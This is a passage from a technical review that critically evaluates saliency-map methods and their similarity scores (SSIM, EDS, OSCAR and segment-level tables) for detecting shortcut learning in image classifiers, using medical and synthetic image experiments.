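The main objection to all such tests is that they require clean training data. An auditor with enough clean images to train 19 networks can usually hold some back and test the suspect network on them. In the COVID experiment, this reveals all four shortcuts, since accuracy drops by at least about 58 percentage points, while the map distances clearly show only one or two of them. An auditor can also compare outputs when accuracies are similar. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) develops a test for differences between retrained networks that uses their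 outputs directly, without maps.

Map distances would be most useful for detecting a shortcut that doesn't reduce performance on clean images, like the watermark in Palepu and Beam's CNN. Dust on ImageNette, which didn't reduce accuracy, may be another such case. But there is no control distance for the CNN and no separate distance for dust on ImageNette, so we don't know whether the maps would reveal a shortcut in a network that performs normally on clean images.

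## Similarity scores and trained classifiers as tests for unknown shortcuts

An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag will mostly look at images that have none. The auditor can then flag a compromised model only if its maps of those images differ from a clean model's. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps and concluded that the methods they tested can't conclusively detect an unknown shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues argued in reply that the maps often contain enough information to detect one, even if people can't see it.

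### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. In each task they tied a cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the pre-puberty images in the training set.

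They classed networks with spurious scores above 0.85 as shortcut models and those with scores below 0.1 as clean models. They trained five networks of each kind from different random seeds and averaged the results. They made the maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but did not test Grad-CAM.

Their four scores are SSIM values. Each compares one cell of the two-by-two design with either another cell or an ideal map that highlights only the cue.

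| Score | Map | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Known Spurious Signal Detection Measure (K-SSD) | Shortcut model, marked image | Ideal map |
| Cause-for-Concern Measure (CCM) | Shortcut model, unmarked image | Clean model, unmarked image |
| False Alarm Measure (FAM) | Clean model, marked image | Shortcut model, marked image |
| FAM-GT ("ground truth") | Clean model, marked image | Ideal map |

K-SSD should be high, because it measures whether a map confirms a shortcut that the auditor already suspects. CCM, FAM and FAM-GT should be low. A high CCM means that a shortcut model's maps of ordinary images look like a clean model's, so an auditor who doesn't know the cue couldn't detect the shortcut from them. A high FAM or FAM-GT means that a clean model's map of a tagged image looks like the map of a model that relies on the tag.

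These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from K-SSD that the maps can confirm a visible cue, and from CCM that the maps do not reveal the tag or the stripes to someone who doesn't know about them. Because FAM is typically higher than CCM, they consider the methods more likely to produce a false alarm than to reveal a defective model when the cue is absent.

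### Does a CCM of 0.37 mean that the maps look normal?

The conclusion about unknown shortcuts doesn't follow from the CCM values for saliency maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are 0.32–0.42 for the tag across the three tasks. On Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, an SSIM of 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. So on unmarked images the shortcut models' maps differ a good deal from the clean models' maps. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.64–0.75, comes close to the result the conclusion describes.

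An auditor sees the maps of only one model, so a difference between two models' maps can't serve as a warning. One could defend the conclusion on this basis, but it also means that a low CCM doesn't show that an auditor would notice anything. The score therefore can't show that a method works. It could at most show that a method fails, if the value were high.

Also, a CCM of 0.37 is evidence of a shortcut only if two clean models typically score higher. Adebayo and colleagues don't report a score for clean models compared with each other, although their five clean networks per condition form ten pairs, enough to calculate one.

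Other experiments give an idea of what it might have been. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the SSIM between the two networks' maps of the same test images. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* gives a lower reference point, the average SSIM between randomly paired maps from a single network trained on chest X-rays.

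| | Two clean networks, same photograph | One network, random pairs of X-ray maps | Clean and shortcut model, same unmarked image (CCM, tag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.16 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.32–0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.31–0.32 | 0.33–0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.21–0.24 | 0.35–0.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 0.44–0.54 | not tested |

The clean and shortcut models in the last column were, if anything, more alike than the two clean networks in the first. The columns come from different images and networks, and Ye and Farnia's networks had no training images in common, which probably lowered their similarity. But the chest X-ray experiments also included pairs of clean networks trained on the same data, and their SmoothGrad maps had an SSIM of only 0.18 on one dataset and 0.27 on the other. On both datasets, the two networks' maps of the same patient were less alike than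 the random pairs, which were one network's maps of two different patients. Retraining alone could easily produce a CCM near 0.37.

The variation between clean networks depends heavily on the setting. In *Signal or noise?*, which examined networks that classify electrocardiograms, SmoothGrad was the most consistent method across random initialisations, with a mean correlation of 0.82. In the chest X-ray experiments, it was the least consistent. For photographs of the retina, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found median correlations generally between 0 and 0.25 for two types of network trained on different portions of the data. Correlations and SSIM values aren't interchangeable, but the results vary enough that a clean-model score for one task can't be taken from a paper about another.

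The scale would have been even less useful for Grad-CAM. Two clean networks already score 0.87, so a Grad-CAM CCM of 0.8 would count as "high similarity" even though it might be unusually low. Two Grad-CAM maps can also have a high SSIM but different peaks. Ye and Farnia compared the 500 brightest pixels of each map, about 1% of the picture at the usual size, and found an average intersection over union of 0.11 for Grad-CAM. If the two sets were equally large, they shared roughly 100 of the 500 pixels. That is far more than chance would produce, but much less agreement than a reader would expect from a score of 0.87.

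### Why SSIM levels are hard to read

Adebayo and colleagues justify their scale by noting that two unrelated images have an SSIM close to zero. Two images of random noise scored below 0.00023, and natural images scored below 0.005. Cardozo and colleagues also compared maps of pure noise, but got an SSIM of 0.996.

Both results are possible because of the way SSIM works. It compares two images window by window and averages the results. For a window with mean values $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, the usual formula is

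$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}, \qquad C_1 = (0.01R)^2,\quad C_2 = (0.03R)^2.$$

Here $R$ is the range of values that the pixels are supposed to have. The constants prevent division by zero, but they also determine how much weak variation affects the score. For example, two independent noise maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have nearly equal means and a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to $C_2/(1/6 + C_2)$. This is 0.005 if $R$ is set to 1, but 0.997 if $R$ is set to 255, the range for ordinary image files. Some mismatch between the strength of the noise and $R$ would explain the figure from Cardozo and colleagues' experiment, though it may not have been this one.

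Empty space has a similar effect. Where both maps are black, the means and variances are zero, so the window scores exactly 1. Suppose one map is black except for a bright tag, another is black except for a dog's nose, and each highlight affects 5% of the windows. The remaining 90% of windows score 1, so the SSIM is about 0.90, even though the maps highlight entirely different places.

Cardozo and colleagues' constructed examples show this. They built their ideal maps, which never give a false alarm, for a task with hearts and ovals. The two models' maps of a marked image highlight different things, yet the FAM of the ideal maps was 0.990, almost the worst possible score on a measure meant to expose false alarms.

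### The false-alarm finding and the blur

This weakness affects the evidence that clean models' maps highlight the tag. Adebayo and colleagues infer this from FAM-GT values above 0.4, but a map can reach 0.4 without highlighting the tag at all if enough of it is dark. Comparing FAM-GT with K-SSD is more informative. Both measure similarity to the same ideal map, so the difference between them shows how much closer the shortcut models' maps are to it than the clean models' maps.

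| K-SSD / FAM-GT for the tag | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |

The only large difference is 0.21, for integrated gradients on the hand X-rays. On the dog photographs, the clean models' saliency maps resemble the tag-only map more than the shortcut models' do, by more than three times the standard error of the difference. An auditor who used these scores to confirm a suspected tag would do well with integrated gradients on the hand X-rays, but couldn't tell shortcut models from clean ones on the dog photographs.

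The result for dogs could mean that the sharp edges of the letters produce large gradients in any network, or that the clean models' maps are darker away from their peaks. The clean network's maps never peaked on the white square in the corner of the car photographs, so a planted mark doesn't always cause false alarms. Measuring the share of attribution inside the tag would decide between the two explanations for the dogs. The same uncertainty also makes a K-SSD of 0.65 weaker evidence of success than it seems.

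FAM is higher than CCM for every method except guided backpropagation on the hand X-rays. If the maps worked as intended, FAM would be lower, because the two kinds of model should differ most on marked images, where one relies on the tag and the other ignores it. One possible reason is a false alarm, since a tag that attracts both networks' gradients makes their maps more alike. However, anything that adds the same structure to both maps, or darkens both backgrounds, would also raise SSIM.

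For the blurred background, the K-SSD of the three methods falls to 0.19–0.21 on hands, 0.13–0.18 on knees and 0.29–0.31 on dogs. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that all the methods perform poorly on this cue, which a person wouldn't notice in the picture. The conclusion is plausible, and it agrees with the lower scores that Zhou and colleagues found for inconspicuous alterations. But some of the fall is probably due to the shape of the ideal map, which presumably fills the whole background for the blur but is a small patch for the tag. A saliency map made up of scattered bright points would match a solid region badly even if every point lay inside it.

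The paper's appendix contains a second set of scores labelled SISM-GT, an abbreviation it doesn't define. If these scores compare the shortcut model's map of a marked image with the ideal map, they should equal K-SSD. For the blur on hands, SISM-GT is 0.70 for saliency maps, 0.84 for SmoothGrad and 0.49 for integrated gradients. These values would reverse the finding, so the finding depends on which table is right.

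On unmarked images, the blur has a lower CCM than the tag (0.24–0.29 against 0.35–0.39 on hands). This could mean that the blur is easier to flag, even though it is the hardest cue to see, but without clean pairs for comparison, this can't be confirmed.

### A classifier in place of the viewer

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a classifier that predicts from a single map whether it came from a clean model or a shortcut model. The Explainer Divergence Score (EDS) is the classifier's accuracy on maps from models that weren't used to train it. If the maps contain no information the classifier can use, the EDS is about 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing. The test doesn't need a separate control for retraining variation, because differences between clean models don't help the classifier distinguish clean models from shortcut models.

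For each shortcut, the experiment used 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones, trained from different starting weights. The classifier learned from the maps of 70 models of each kind and was tested on the maps of the other 30. Splitting by model matters because a classifier could otherwise memorise the quirks of individual networks. The pictures were also divided into separate sets, with 80% used to train the models, 14% to train the classifier and 6% for the final test.

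The score has a basis in information theory. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a map comes from a clean or a shortcut model. Before seeing the map, one is uncertain by exactly 1 bit. Let $P$ be the distribution of maps from clean models and $Q$ the distribution from shortcut models. The average reduction in uncertainty from seeing a map is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*,

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P + Q),$$

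where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For example, if 80% of shortcut models' maps and 20% of clean models' maps have a bright corner, and nothing else distinguishes them, the divergence is 0.28 bits. The best possible guess, "shortcut" whenever the corner is bright, is right 80% of the time.

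A classifier that outputs probabilities has an average loss, also in bits, of

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q) + \text{gap},$$

where the gap measures how far its probabilities are from the correct ones. With a perfect classifier the gap is zero, and the loss reveals the divergence. Cardozo and colleagues found that real classifiers seldom come close enough for this. A few confident errors can also make the loss arbitrarily large, so they used accuracy instead.

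Accuracy still gives a lower limit on the divergence. By a standard inequality, a classifier with accuracy $a$ on equally frequent classes implies that

$$D_{\text{JS}} \ge 1 + a\log_2 a + (1 - a)\log_2(1 - a).$$

An accuracy of 0.72 means there are at least about 0.14 bits of information, and an accuracy of 0.83 means at least about 0.34 bits. Accuracy doesn't set an upper limit, because a better classifier might find more. A high EDS therefore shows that information is present, but an EDS of 0.5 doesn't prove that it is absent.

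### Noise scores 0.51, and real maps score up to 1.00

Cardozo and colleagues checked the measure on the constructed maps of hearts and ovals, the same maps with noise added, and maps of pure noise.

| Constructed maps | EDS, all images | EDS, unmarked images of the other class | CCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.823 | 0.492 | 0.991 |
| Ideal with noise | 0.702 | 0.459 | 0.993 |
| Noise only | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.996 |

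CCM ranks the three correctly, since a lower value means a larger difference between the models. But the ideal method and the useless one differ by only 0.005, so a reader who saw only the 0.996 couldn't tell that the maps were noise. With EDS, the useless method scores at chance, as it should.

The classifier's overall accuracy on the ideal maps is below 1.00 partly because it has to guess on one of the four groups of images. In that group, unmarked images of the other class, the ideal maps of both kinds of model highlight the shape by design. In the other three groups the maps always differ, yet accuracy is 0.90–0.96, so the classifier misses some of the information even in this simple case.

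The experiments with real maps used integrated gradients on two collections of artificial pictures. dSprites contains flat white shapes on black, and 3dshapes contains computer-drawn solid objects in a coloured room. The networks had to name the shape. The shortcuts were a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image.

| | All images | Unmarked, shortcut's class | Unmarked, other classes | CCM |
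|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

On 3dshapes, a single map was nearly always enough to identify a shortcut model, even when the image had no mark and belonged to a class unrelated to the shortcut. This was also true of the noise shortcut, a diffuse cue that no map could localize. The CCM values in the same experiments all count as high similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' scale, so the maps would have seemed useless by that measure.

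The ranking of explanation methods depended on the dataset. Lists of the most influential training images scored 0.80–0.89 on dSprites, where they matched or beat the maps on every shortcut, but only 0.68–0.87 on 3dshapes.

These scores are accuracies per map, but an auditor wants to judge a whole model and can compute as many maps as needed. For the square on unmarked dSprites images of other classes, the accuracy is 0.59 per map. A majority vote over 101 such maps would be right about 97% of the time if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a network whose map looks clean on one image is likely to produce clean-looking maps on others. The final test also contains only 60 models, so even if the classifier judged all of them correctly, its error rate on further models could be as high as about 5%.

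### What the classifier might have learned

The classifier needed maps from 70 models that relied on the same shortcut, so somebody had to know the shortcut and plant it in each one. Cardozo and colleagues describe the task as detecting unknown shortcuts, and the classifier isn't given the mark's appearance or location. But it learns from labelled examples how this particular mark changes a network's maps, and an engineer who receives one finished network has no such examples. All the published scores come from training and testing on the same shortcut. Training the classifier on models with the square and the stripe, then testing it on models that rely on the noise, would come much closer to the engineer's problem.

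The classifier may also be recognising something other than reliance on the mark. Cardozo and colleagues define ideal maps of unmarked images from other classes as the same for both kinds of model. The constructed maps scored 0.49 on these images, while integrated gradients scored 0.59–0.69 and 0.98–1.00. The integrated gradients maps therefore contain information that, under this definition, a correct map wouldn't have.

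Some of it may be legitimate. A network can treat the absence of the square as evidence, as in the wrist example, and a correct map would then highlight the empty corner. This could partly explain the high scores on 3dshapes.

It is less likely on dSprites. If the baseline is the usual black image, every black pixel matches it and gets an attribution of zero, so the empty corner of an unmarked image can't appear in the map, however the network uses that corner. Yet the classifier was right on 84–90% of unmarked images of the shortcut's class, so it must have relied on the attributions to the shape itself.

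By completeness, those attributions sum to the network's class score minus the baseline image's score, so the classifier could recover this difference by adding them up. A network that has learned to recognise hearts by a square is likely to give an unmarked heart a low score or misclassify it. If so, the classifier could detect the shortcut model without using where the attributions fall, and an auditor could detect it without a map by testing the network on unmarked hearts. Comparing the classifier with a second one given only the networks' scores would show how much the maps add. None of the explanation methods in the comparison serves as this control.

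The two groups of models learned from different images, and training on marked images may leave traces in a network's weights even if the network ignores the mark when classifying. Cardozo and colleagues' results for a third explanation method strengthen this concern. The method identifies which named concepts a network represents internally, and it too scored above chance on unmarked images of unrelated classes, which surprised them. They suggest that relying on a shortcut changes how a network extracts features for every class. That would be a real effect of the shortcut, but a side effect of the training data could produce the same result.

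To distinguish exposure to the square from reliance on it, someone could train a third group of networks on pictures with the square added at random, so that it appears equally often in every class and doesn't predict the label. If the classifier labels these networks as shortcut models, it is detecting exposure. If it labels them as clean, the case that it detects reliance is much stronger. Networks with intermediate spurious scores would provide a further test, because a classifier that detects reliance should become more confident that a network is a shortcut model as the network's score rises.

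The pictures are also unusually favourable because they are noise-free drawings that differ in a few controlled properties, so networks trained on them have little else to learn. In photographs and X-rays, retraining may produce far more variation, which would make the classifier's task harder. Scores already differ between the two datasets, 0.80 against 1.00 for the same kind of square, which is a reason not to assume that the result carries over.

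A classifier with seemingly good accuracy can still be of little practical use if the shortcut is rare. Suppose that one model in 20 relies on the square and that the classifier labels 80% of both kinds of model correctly. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 40 of the 50 shortcut models and 190 of the 950 clean ones, so only about 17% of the flagged models would rely on the square.

### How a map can contain information that a viewer can't use

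The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different questions. Adebayo and colleagues test whether an auditor could notice a problem, whereas Cardozo and colleagues test whether a program with many labelled examples could detect one. In the Adebayo user study, participants didn't conclusively reject shortcut models when nobody had warned them about the cue. The answers can differ because a program could detect a small difference spread over a whole map that a person might miss.

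Suppose that relying on a shortcut shifts the average attribution of every pixel in a 64 × 64 map, the size of a dSprites image, up or down by 0.05 standard deviations. A guess based on one pixel about whether the model relies on the shortcut would be right 51% of the time. A program could instead combine all 4,096 pixels, adding those that shift up and subtracting those that shift down. If the pixels' random variation is independent, the program's average totals for the two kinds of map are $0.05 \times \sqrt{4096} = 3.2$ standard deviations apart, and it is right about 95% of the time. To a person, the two kinds of map would look the same, because no pixel or region stands out in either.

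The program has to learn from the labelled maps which pixels shift up and which shift down. A viewer can't learn this from the map of a single suspect network. Even a simpler difference, such as an overall strength 10% below normal, can't be recognised without having seen what is normal for that task and type of network.

Displaying a map can also remove information. In the earlier tests with random weights, integrated gradients kept the outline of the picture but not the signs. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people can't distinguish networks with widely different weights by looking at such maps. A program that receives the signed values has an advantage over a person who sees only a heatmap of their magnitudes.

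An auditor with several clean models could make some of the hidden information visible by subtracting the clean models' average attribution at each pixel, dividing by their standard deviation, and displaying the result instead of the original map. A corner that is slightly but consistently brighter than in clean models would then stand out. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations in every pixel would still be too small to see. For such a shortcut, a program could at best use the maps of unmarked images to detect that the network differs from the clean ones. The auditor would then know to distrust the network, but wouldn't know what the cue is, and so wouldn't know which images to collect or what to remove from the training data.

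## Audits that combine maps over a whole dataset

A single attribution map is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a sharp edge, an unusual image or a quirk of one training run can brighten a corner of the map just as easily. An auditor can reduce some of this noise by combining maps from hundreds of images.

Suppose a shortcut raises the corner's attribution by 0.2 times its standard deviation across images. That shift is too small to notice in a single map, but averaging 400 maps shrinks the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{400} = 20$ if the images vary independently, so the shift becomes four standard errors. However, if the network's random starting weights happen to raise the corner's attribution, they will do so in all 400 maps. Averaging won't remove that effect, so the auditor still needs another network for comparison.

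### Ranking regions in three networks

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* introduces OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations), which tests whether a model relies on a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. The auditor needs to know which images have the attribute, but not which pixels reveal it. OSCAR compares three networks:

- the **audited model**, which predicts the label;
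- a **balanced model**, which learned the same label from data in which the label and the attribute are roughly unrelated;
- an **attribute model**, which learned to predict the attribute from the balanced model's training images.

If the audited model relies on the attribute, its maps should resemble the attribute model's in ways that the balanced model's maps don't explain. The test has five steps:

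1. Compute a map of every test image for each network, using the class that the network predicts. The main experiments use Grad-CAM.
2. Cut the maps into the same regions, such as the squares of a grid, and average the attribution within each region.
3. Rank the regions of each image, with 1 for the most important.
4. Take each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one list of ranks per network.
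5. Fit the audited model's list to the balanced model's list with a straight line and keep the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted ranks. Do the same for the attribute model's list, then correlate the two sets of residuals.

The result is a *partial correlation*. Because OSCAR uses ranks, the overall strength of a network's maps does not affect this correlation, though it does affect the L2 distance.

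Here is an example with five regions of a face. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the suspected attribute is gender.

| | Balanced model | Attribute model | Audited model | Attribute residual | Audited residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.92 |
| Eyes | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.28 |
| Chin | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 4.00 |
| Neck | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.12 |
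| Background | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.12 |

The products add up to 7.2, and the squared residuals to 6.4 for the attribute model and 9.1 for the audited model. The partial correlation is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{7.2}{\sqrt{6.4 \times 9.1}} \approx 0.94.$$

OSCAR shuffles the regions 10,000 times and recalculates the correlation each time to see whether chance could produce such a value. It also resamples the test images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval. Five regions have only 120 possible orders, so the p-value could not be below 1/120, but real audits use dozens or hundreds of regions.

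The products also show which regions produce the correlation, and OSCAR maps a scaled version of them. The chin contributes most here, as it should. Hair comes second because both networks rank it *lower* than the balanced model's list predicts, and two residuals with the same sign have a positive product. A region may therefore be bright on this map because both networks rank it lower than predicted.

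The partial correlation also does not measure how far the audited model departs from the balanced one. If the two models rank the regions identically except that two neighbours in the ranking have swapped places, the partial correlation is 0.46 when those neighbours are hair and eyes, but −0.69 when they are chin and neck. Retraining alone could cause such a swap.

The partial correlation can also be positive without a shortcut. Suppose all three networks have a bias towards the centre of the picture, and each list is the sum of this shared bias and independent noise of equal variance. Any two lists then have a correlation of 0.5. Because the balanced model's list is noisy, controlling for it removes only part of the shared bias, and the partial correlation is $(0.5 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.33$. With many regions, this would be significant in the shuffling test. To rule out this explanation,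 an auditor can compute the same value with a second balanced model in place of the audited one.

### Faces, chest X-rays and brain scans

The researchers selected training images so that the label and the attribute nearly always went together, instead of planting a mark in the images. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the audited model's training set had 4,975 images of blond women, 4,975 of men with other hair colours, and 25 each of blond men and of women who weren't blond. The attribute was sex in both CheXpert, where the label was fluid around the lungs, and a collection of brain MRI scans, where the label was Alzheimer's disease.

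Accuracy tests confirmed that the audited models relied on the attribute. On test sets with equal numbers of all four combinations, the models' accuracy on the worst combination was only 17–21% for CelebA and 26–35% for CheXpert.

The partial correlations were high for every way of dividing the images. The table also gives the results of a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict the attribute from a network's internal features.

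| | Partial correlation, shortcut model | Probe AUC, shortcut model | Probe AUC, balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain MRI, ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

The researchers then raised the share of exceptions, such as blond men, from 0.5% of the CelebA and CheXpert training images to 10, 20, 30 and 40%. As the worst group's accuracy improved, the partial correlation fell towards zero on CheXpert and from strongly positive to negative on CelebA. The decline is better evidence than the high values alone, since the correlation should have stayed high if the networks resembled each other only because they all favour the centre of the picture.

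The researchers read the negative values on CelebA as a sign that the gender cues are localised, and the decline to zero on CheXpert as a sign of diffuse ones. The five-region example suggests another explanation for the negative values. As the training data become balanced, the audited model's ranks approach the balanced model's, and the remaining differences can go in either direction. Stability across random seeds doesn't rule this out, because the differences could have a consistent cause unrelated to the shortcut. The rule is also based on two datasets, and nobody knows exactly where the cues are in either.

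An auditor can't use the size of the correlation to compare how much different types of network rely on a shortcut. InceptionV3 has a lower correlation than ResNet-50 on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy is also slightly lower (17% against 21%).

The p-values also make weak correlations look more significant than they are, because shuffling treats the 256 regions of the 16 × 16 grid as independent. For pictures of this size, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 cells, and Grad-CAM fills the grid by interpolating between them. A partial correlation must exceed about 0.12 to be significant at the 5% level with 256 independent regions, but about 0.28 with 49. The difference matters for the values near zero in the balanced data, but not for a correlation of 0.9.

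Grad-CAM is the only one of the four methods used in these experiments. The researchers also tried layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. On CelebA, the correlations from LRP and Grad-CAM maps were similarly stable over repeated training for ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, but LRP was more stable for VGG-16 and Grad-CAM for MobileNetV3. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, gave a similar pattern with a version of LRP made for transformers.

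### Encoding an attribute and relying on it

The probe predicted gender almost perfectly from the balanced CelebA models, whose worst-group accuracy was much higher than the shortcut models'. A network *encodes* an attribute if its internal features contain information about it, and *relies* on the attribute only if that information affects its answers. A network that has learned to describe faces in detail may well have a feature for beards, even if that feature doesn't affect its score for blond hair.

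Linear probes can often recover sensitive attributes from a network's internal features, according to the overview in *ShortKit-ML*. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) found that how strongly a medical model encodes an attribute is a poor measure of how much the model uses it. The results in the table above are mostly consistent with this, since balancing the data lowered the probe's AUC by 0.04 or less in four of the five cases. The exception was InceptionV3 on CheXpert, where the AUC fell by 0.12.

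The OSCAR researchers also removed the direction in the feature space that the probe used to predict the attribute, and the networks' answers hardly changed. They conclude that the reliance is spread over several signals or places in the image rather than confined to a single direction. But the probe may instead have found a direction that encodes the attribute but that the classifier never used, so a successful probe doesn't confirm a shortcut.

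### Weakening the suspicious regions

A correlation between maps doesn't prove that the highlighted regions cause the errors. To test whether they do, the researchers changed the networks' internal features just before the final layer, weakening those in regions that OSCAR linked to the attribute and strengthening those in regions it linked to the task. As a control, they repeated this with each map's values shifted to distant locations.

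| Worst-group accuracy | Before | OSCAR's regions | Shifted regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1 ± 19.8% |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1 ± 10.9% |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2 ± 15.0% |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1 ± 11.5% |

For ResNet-50 on CelebA, the improvement is 54 percentage points, and the result is 2.7 standard deviations above the average for shifted regions. This is good evidence that OSCAR found places that affect that network's predictions. The other three results are within about one standard deviation of the control. On CheXpert, the task may be part of the difficulty, because fluid doesn't collect in the same place in every patient.

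The researchers chose the strength of the changes based on worst-group accuracy in three quarters of the test images, and measured the result on the remaining quarter. The repair therefore needs images with known labels and attributes.

### When OSCAR can be used

OSCAR can confirm a suspected shortcut and suggest where it is, even if people can't see the cue. It can't discover an attribute nobody has recorded. An auditor could run it for every recorded attribute, such as scanner, hospital and sex, but would have to allow for the extra false alarms from so many tests.

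The auditor also needs enough data to train a balanced model, and the balance is only approximate. In the balanced CelebA data, 50% of the women and 35% of the men are blond, so gender still partly predicts hair colour. The researchers don't assume that their balanced models are free of shortcuts. If a balanced model relies on the same shortcut as the audited one, the straight-line fit can remove part of the evidence.

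With the same labels, an auditor can measure accuracy for each combination of label and attribute, which already revealed the problem in these experiments. OSCAR mainly adds information about location. It might also help the auditor interpret an accuracy gap, which may arise because a disease is harder to recognise in one group.

The images must line up so that each region contains roughly the same part of the face or body in every image. Even then, a small cue can produce only a low correlation. Suppose a tag occupies one of 256 regions, and both the audited model and the attribute model rank that region 128 places higher than predicted. If the other residuals are independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 places, the partial correlation is only about 0.14. The tag would still stand out on the map of products, so an auditor should look at this map even if the correlation is low.

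Rare cues are harder to find because OSCAR uses medians. If a region jumps to rank 1 on the 20% of images that contain a mark, its median rank moves only to the 37.5th percentile of its ranks on unmarked images. An auditor who suspects a mark could run the test on marked images alone.

### Averaging by name instead of position

If a watermark can appear in any corner, averaging maps by position spreads its attribution over all four corners. Clustering maps by position, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, would probably split the watermark among several clusters. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* instead averages attribution over named parts of the picture, such as "eyes" or "watermark", wherever they appear.

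A segmentation program first outlines the named parts. For a part that covers the set of pixels $M$, its score is the absolute value of the average attribution,

$$\left|\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} A_p\right|,$$

where $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ and $|M|$ is the number of pixels. Positive and negative values within a part cancel, so a part scores highly only if most of it pushes the decision in one direction. The scores and ranks of all the parts in an image form a *Segment Attribution Table*, and the auditor combines the tables of many images.

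A rare cue can look unimportant if the auditor ranks it last in every image where it is missing. For example, if a watermark appears on 20 of 100 images and has rank 1 each time, its average rank over those 20 images is 1. If the segmentation program finds 11 other parts in every image and the watermark gets the last rank, 12, on the other 80, its average over all 100 is 9.8. The researchers use both averages. In their comparison of six attribution methods on photographs of chihuahuas, the methods largely agreed about which parts mattered. The researchers warn that this agreement can be misleading because they used the average that ranks missing parts last, which favours the parts that the program finds most often, whatever the attribution method.

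Their main test used photographs of horses and zebras. They put watermarks with varying text in a random corner of some zebra images, trained one network for each proportion of watermarked zebra images, and computed LRP maps on a test set in which every zebra image had a watermark. The watermark was clearly influential once at least 15% of the zebra images in training had one. Sharp edges alone don't explain this, because the test images were the same for every network, so edges would have raised the watermark's rank at all proportions.

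At 25%, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3, but accuracy on marked images was only 3.6 percentage points higher than on unmarked ones. By the end of the series, the rank had improved to about 1.5 and the difference in accuracy had grown to 50 points. The network then classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every other image as a horse. The researchers conclude that the tables reveal a shortcut before accuracy does.

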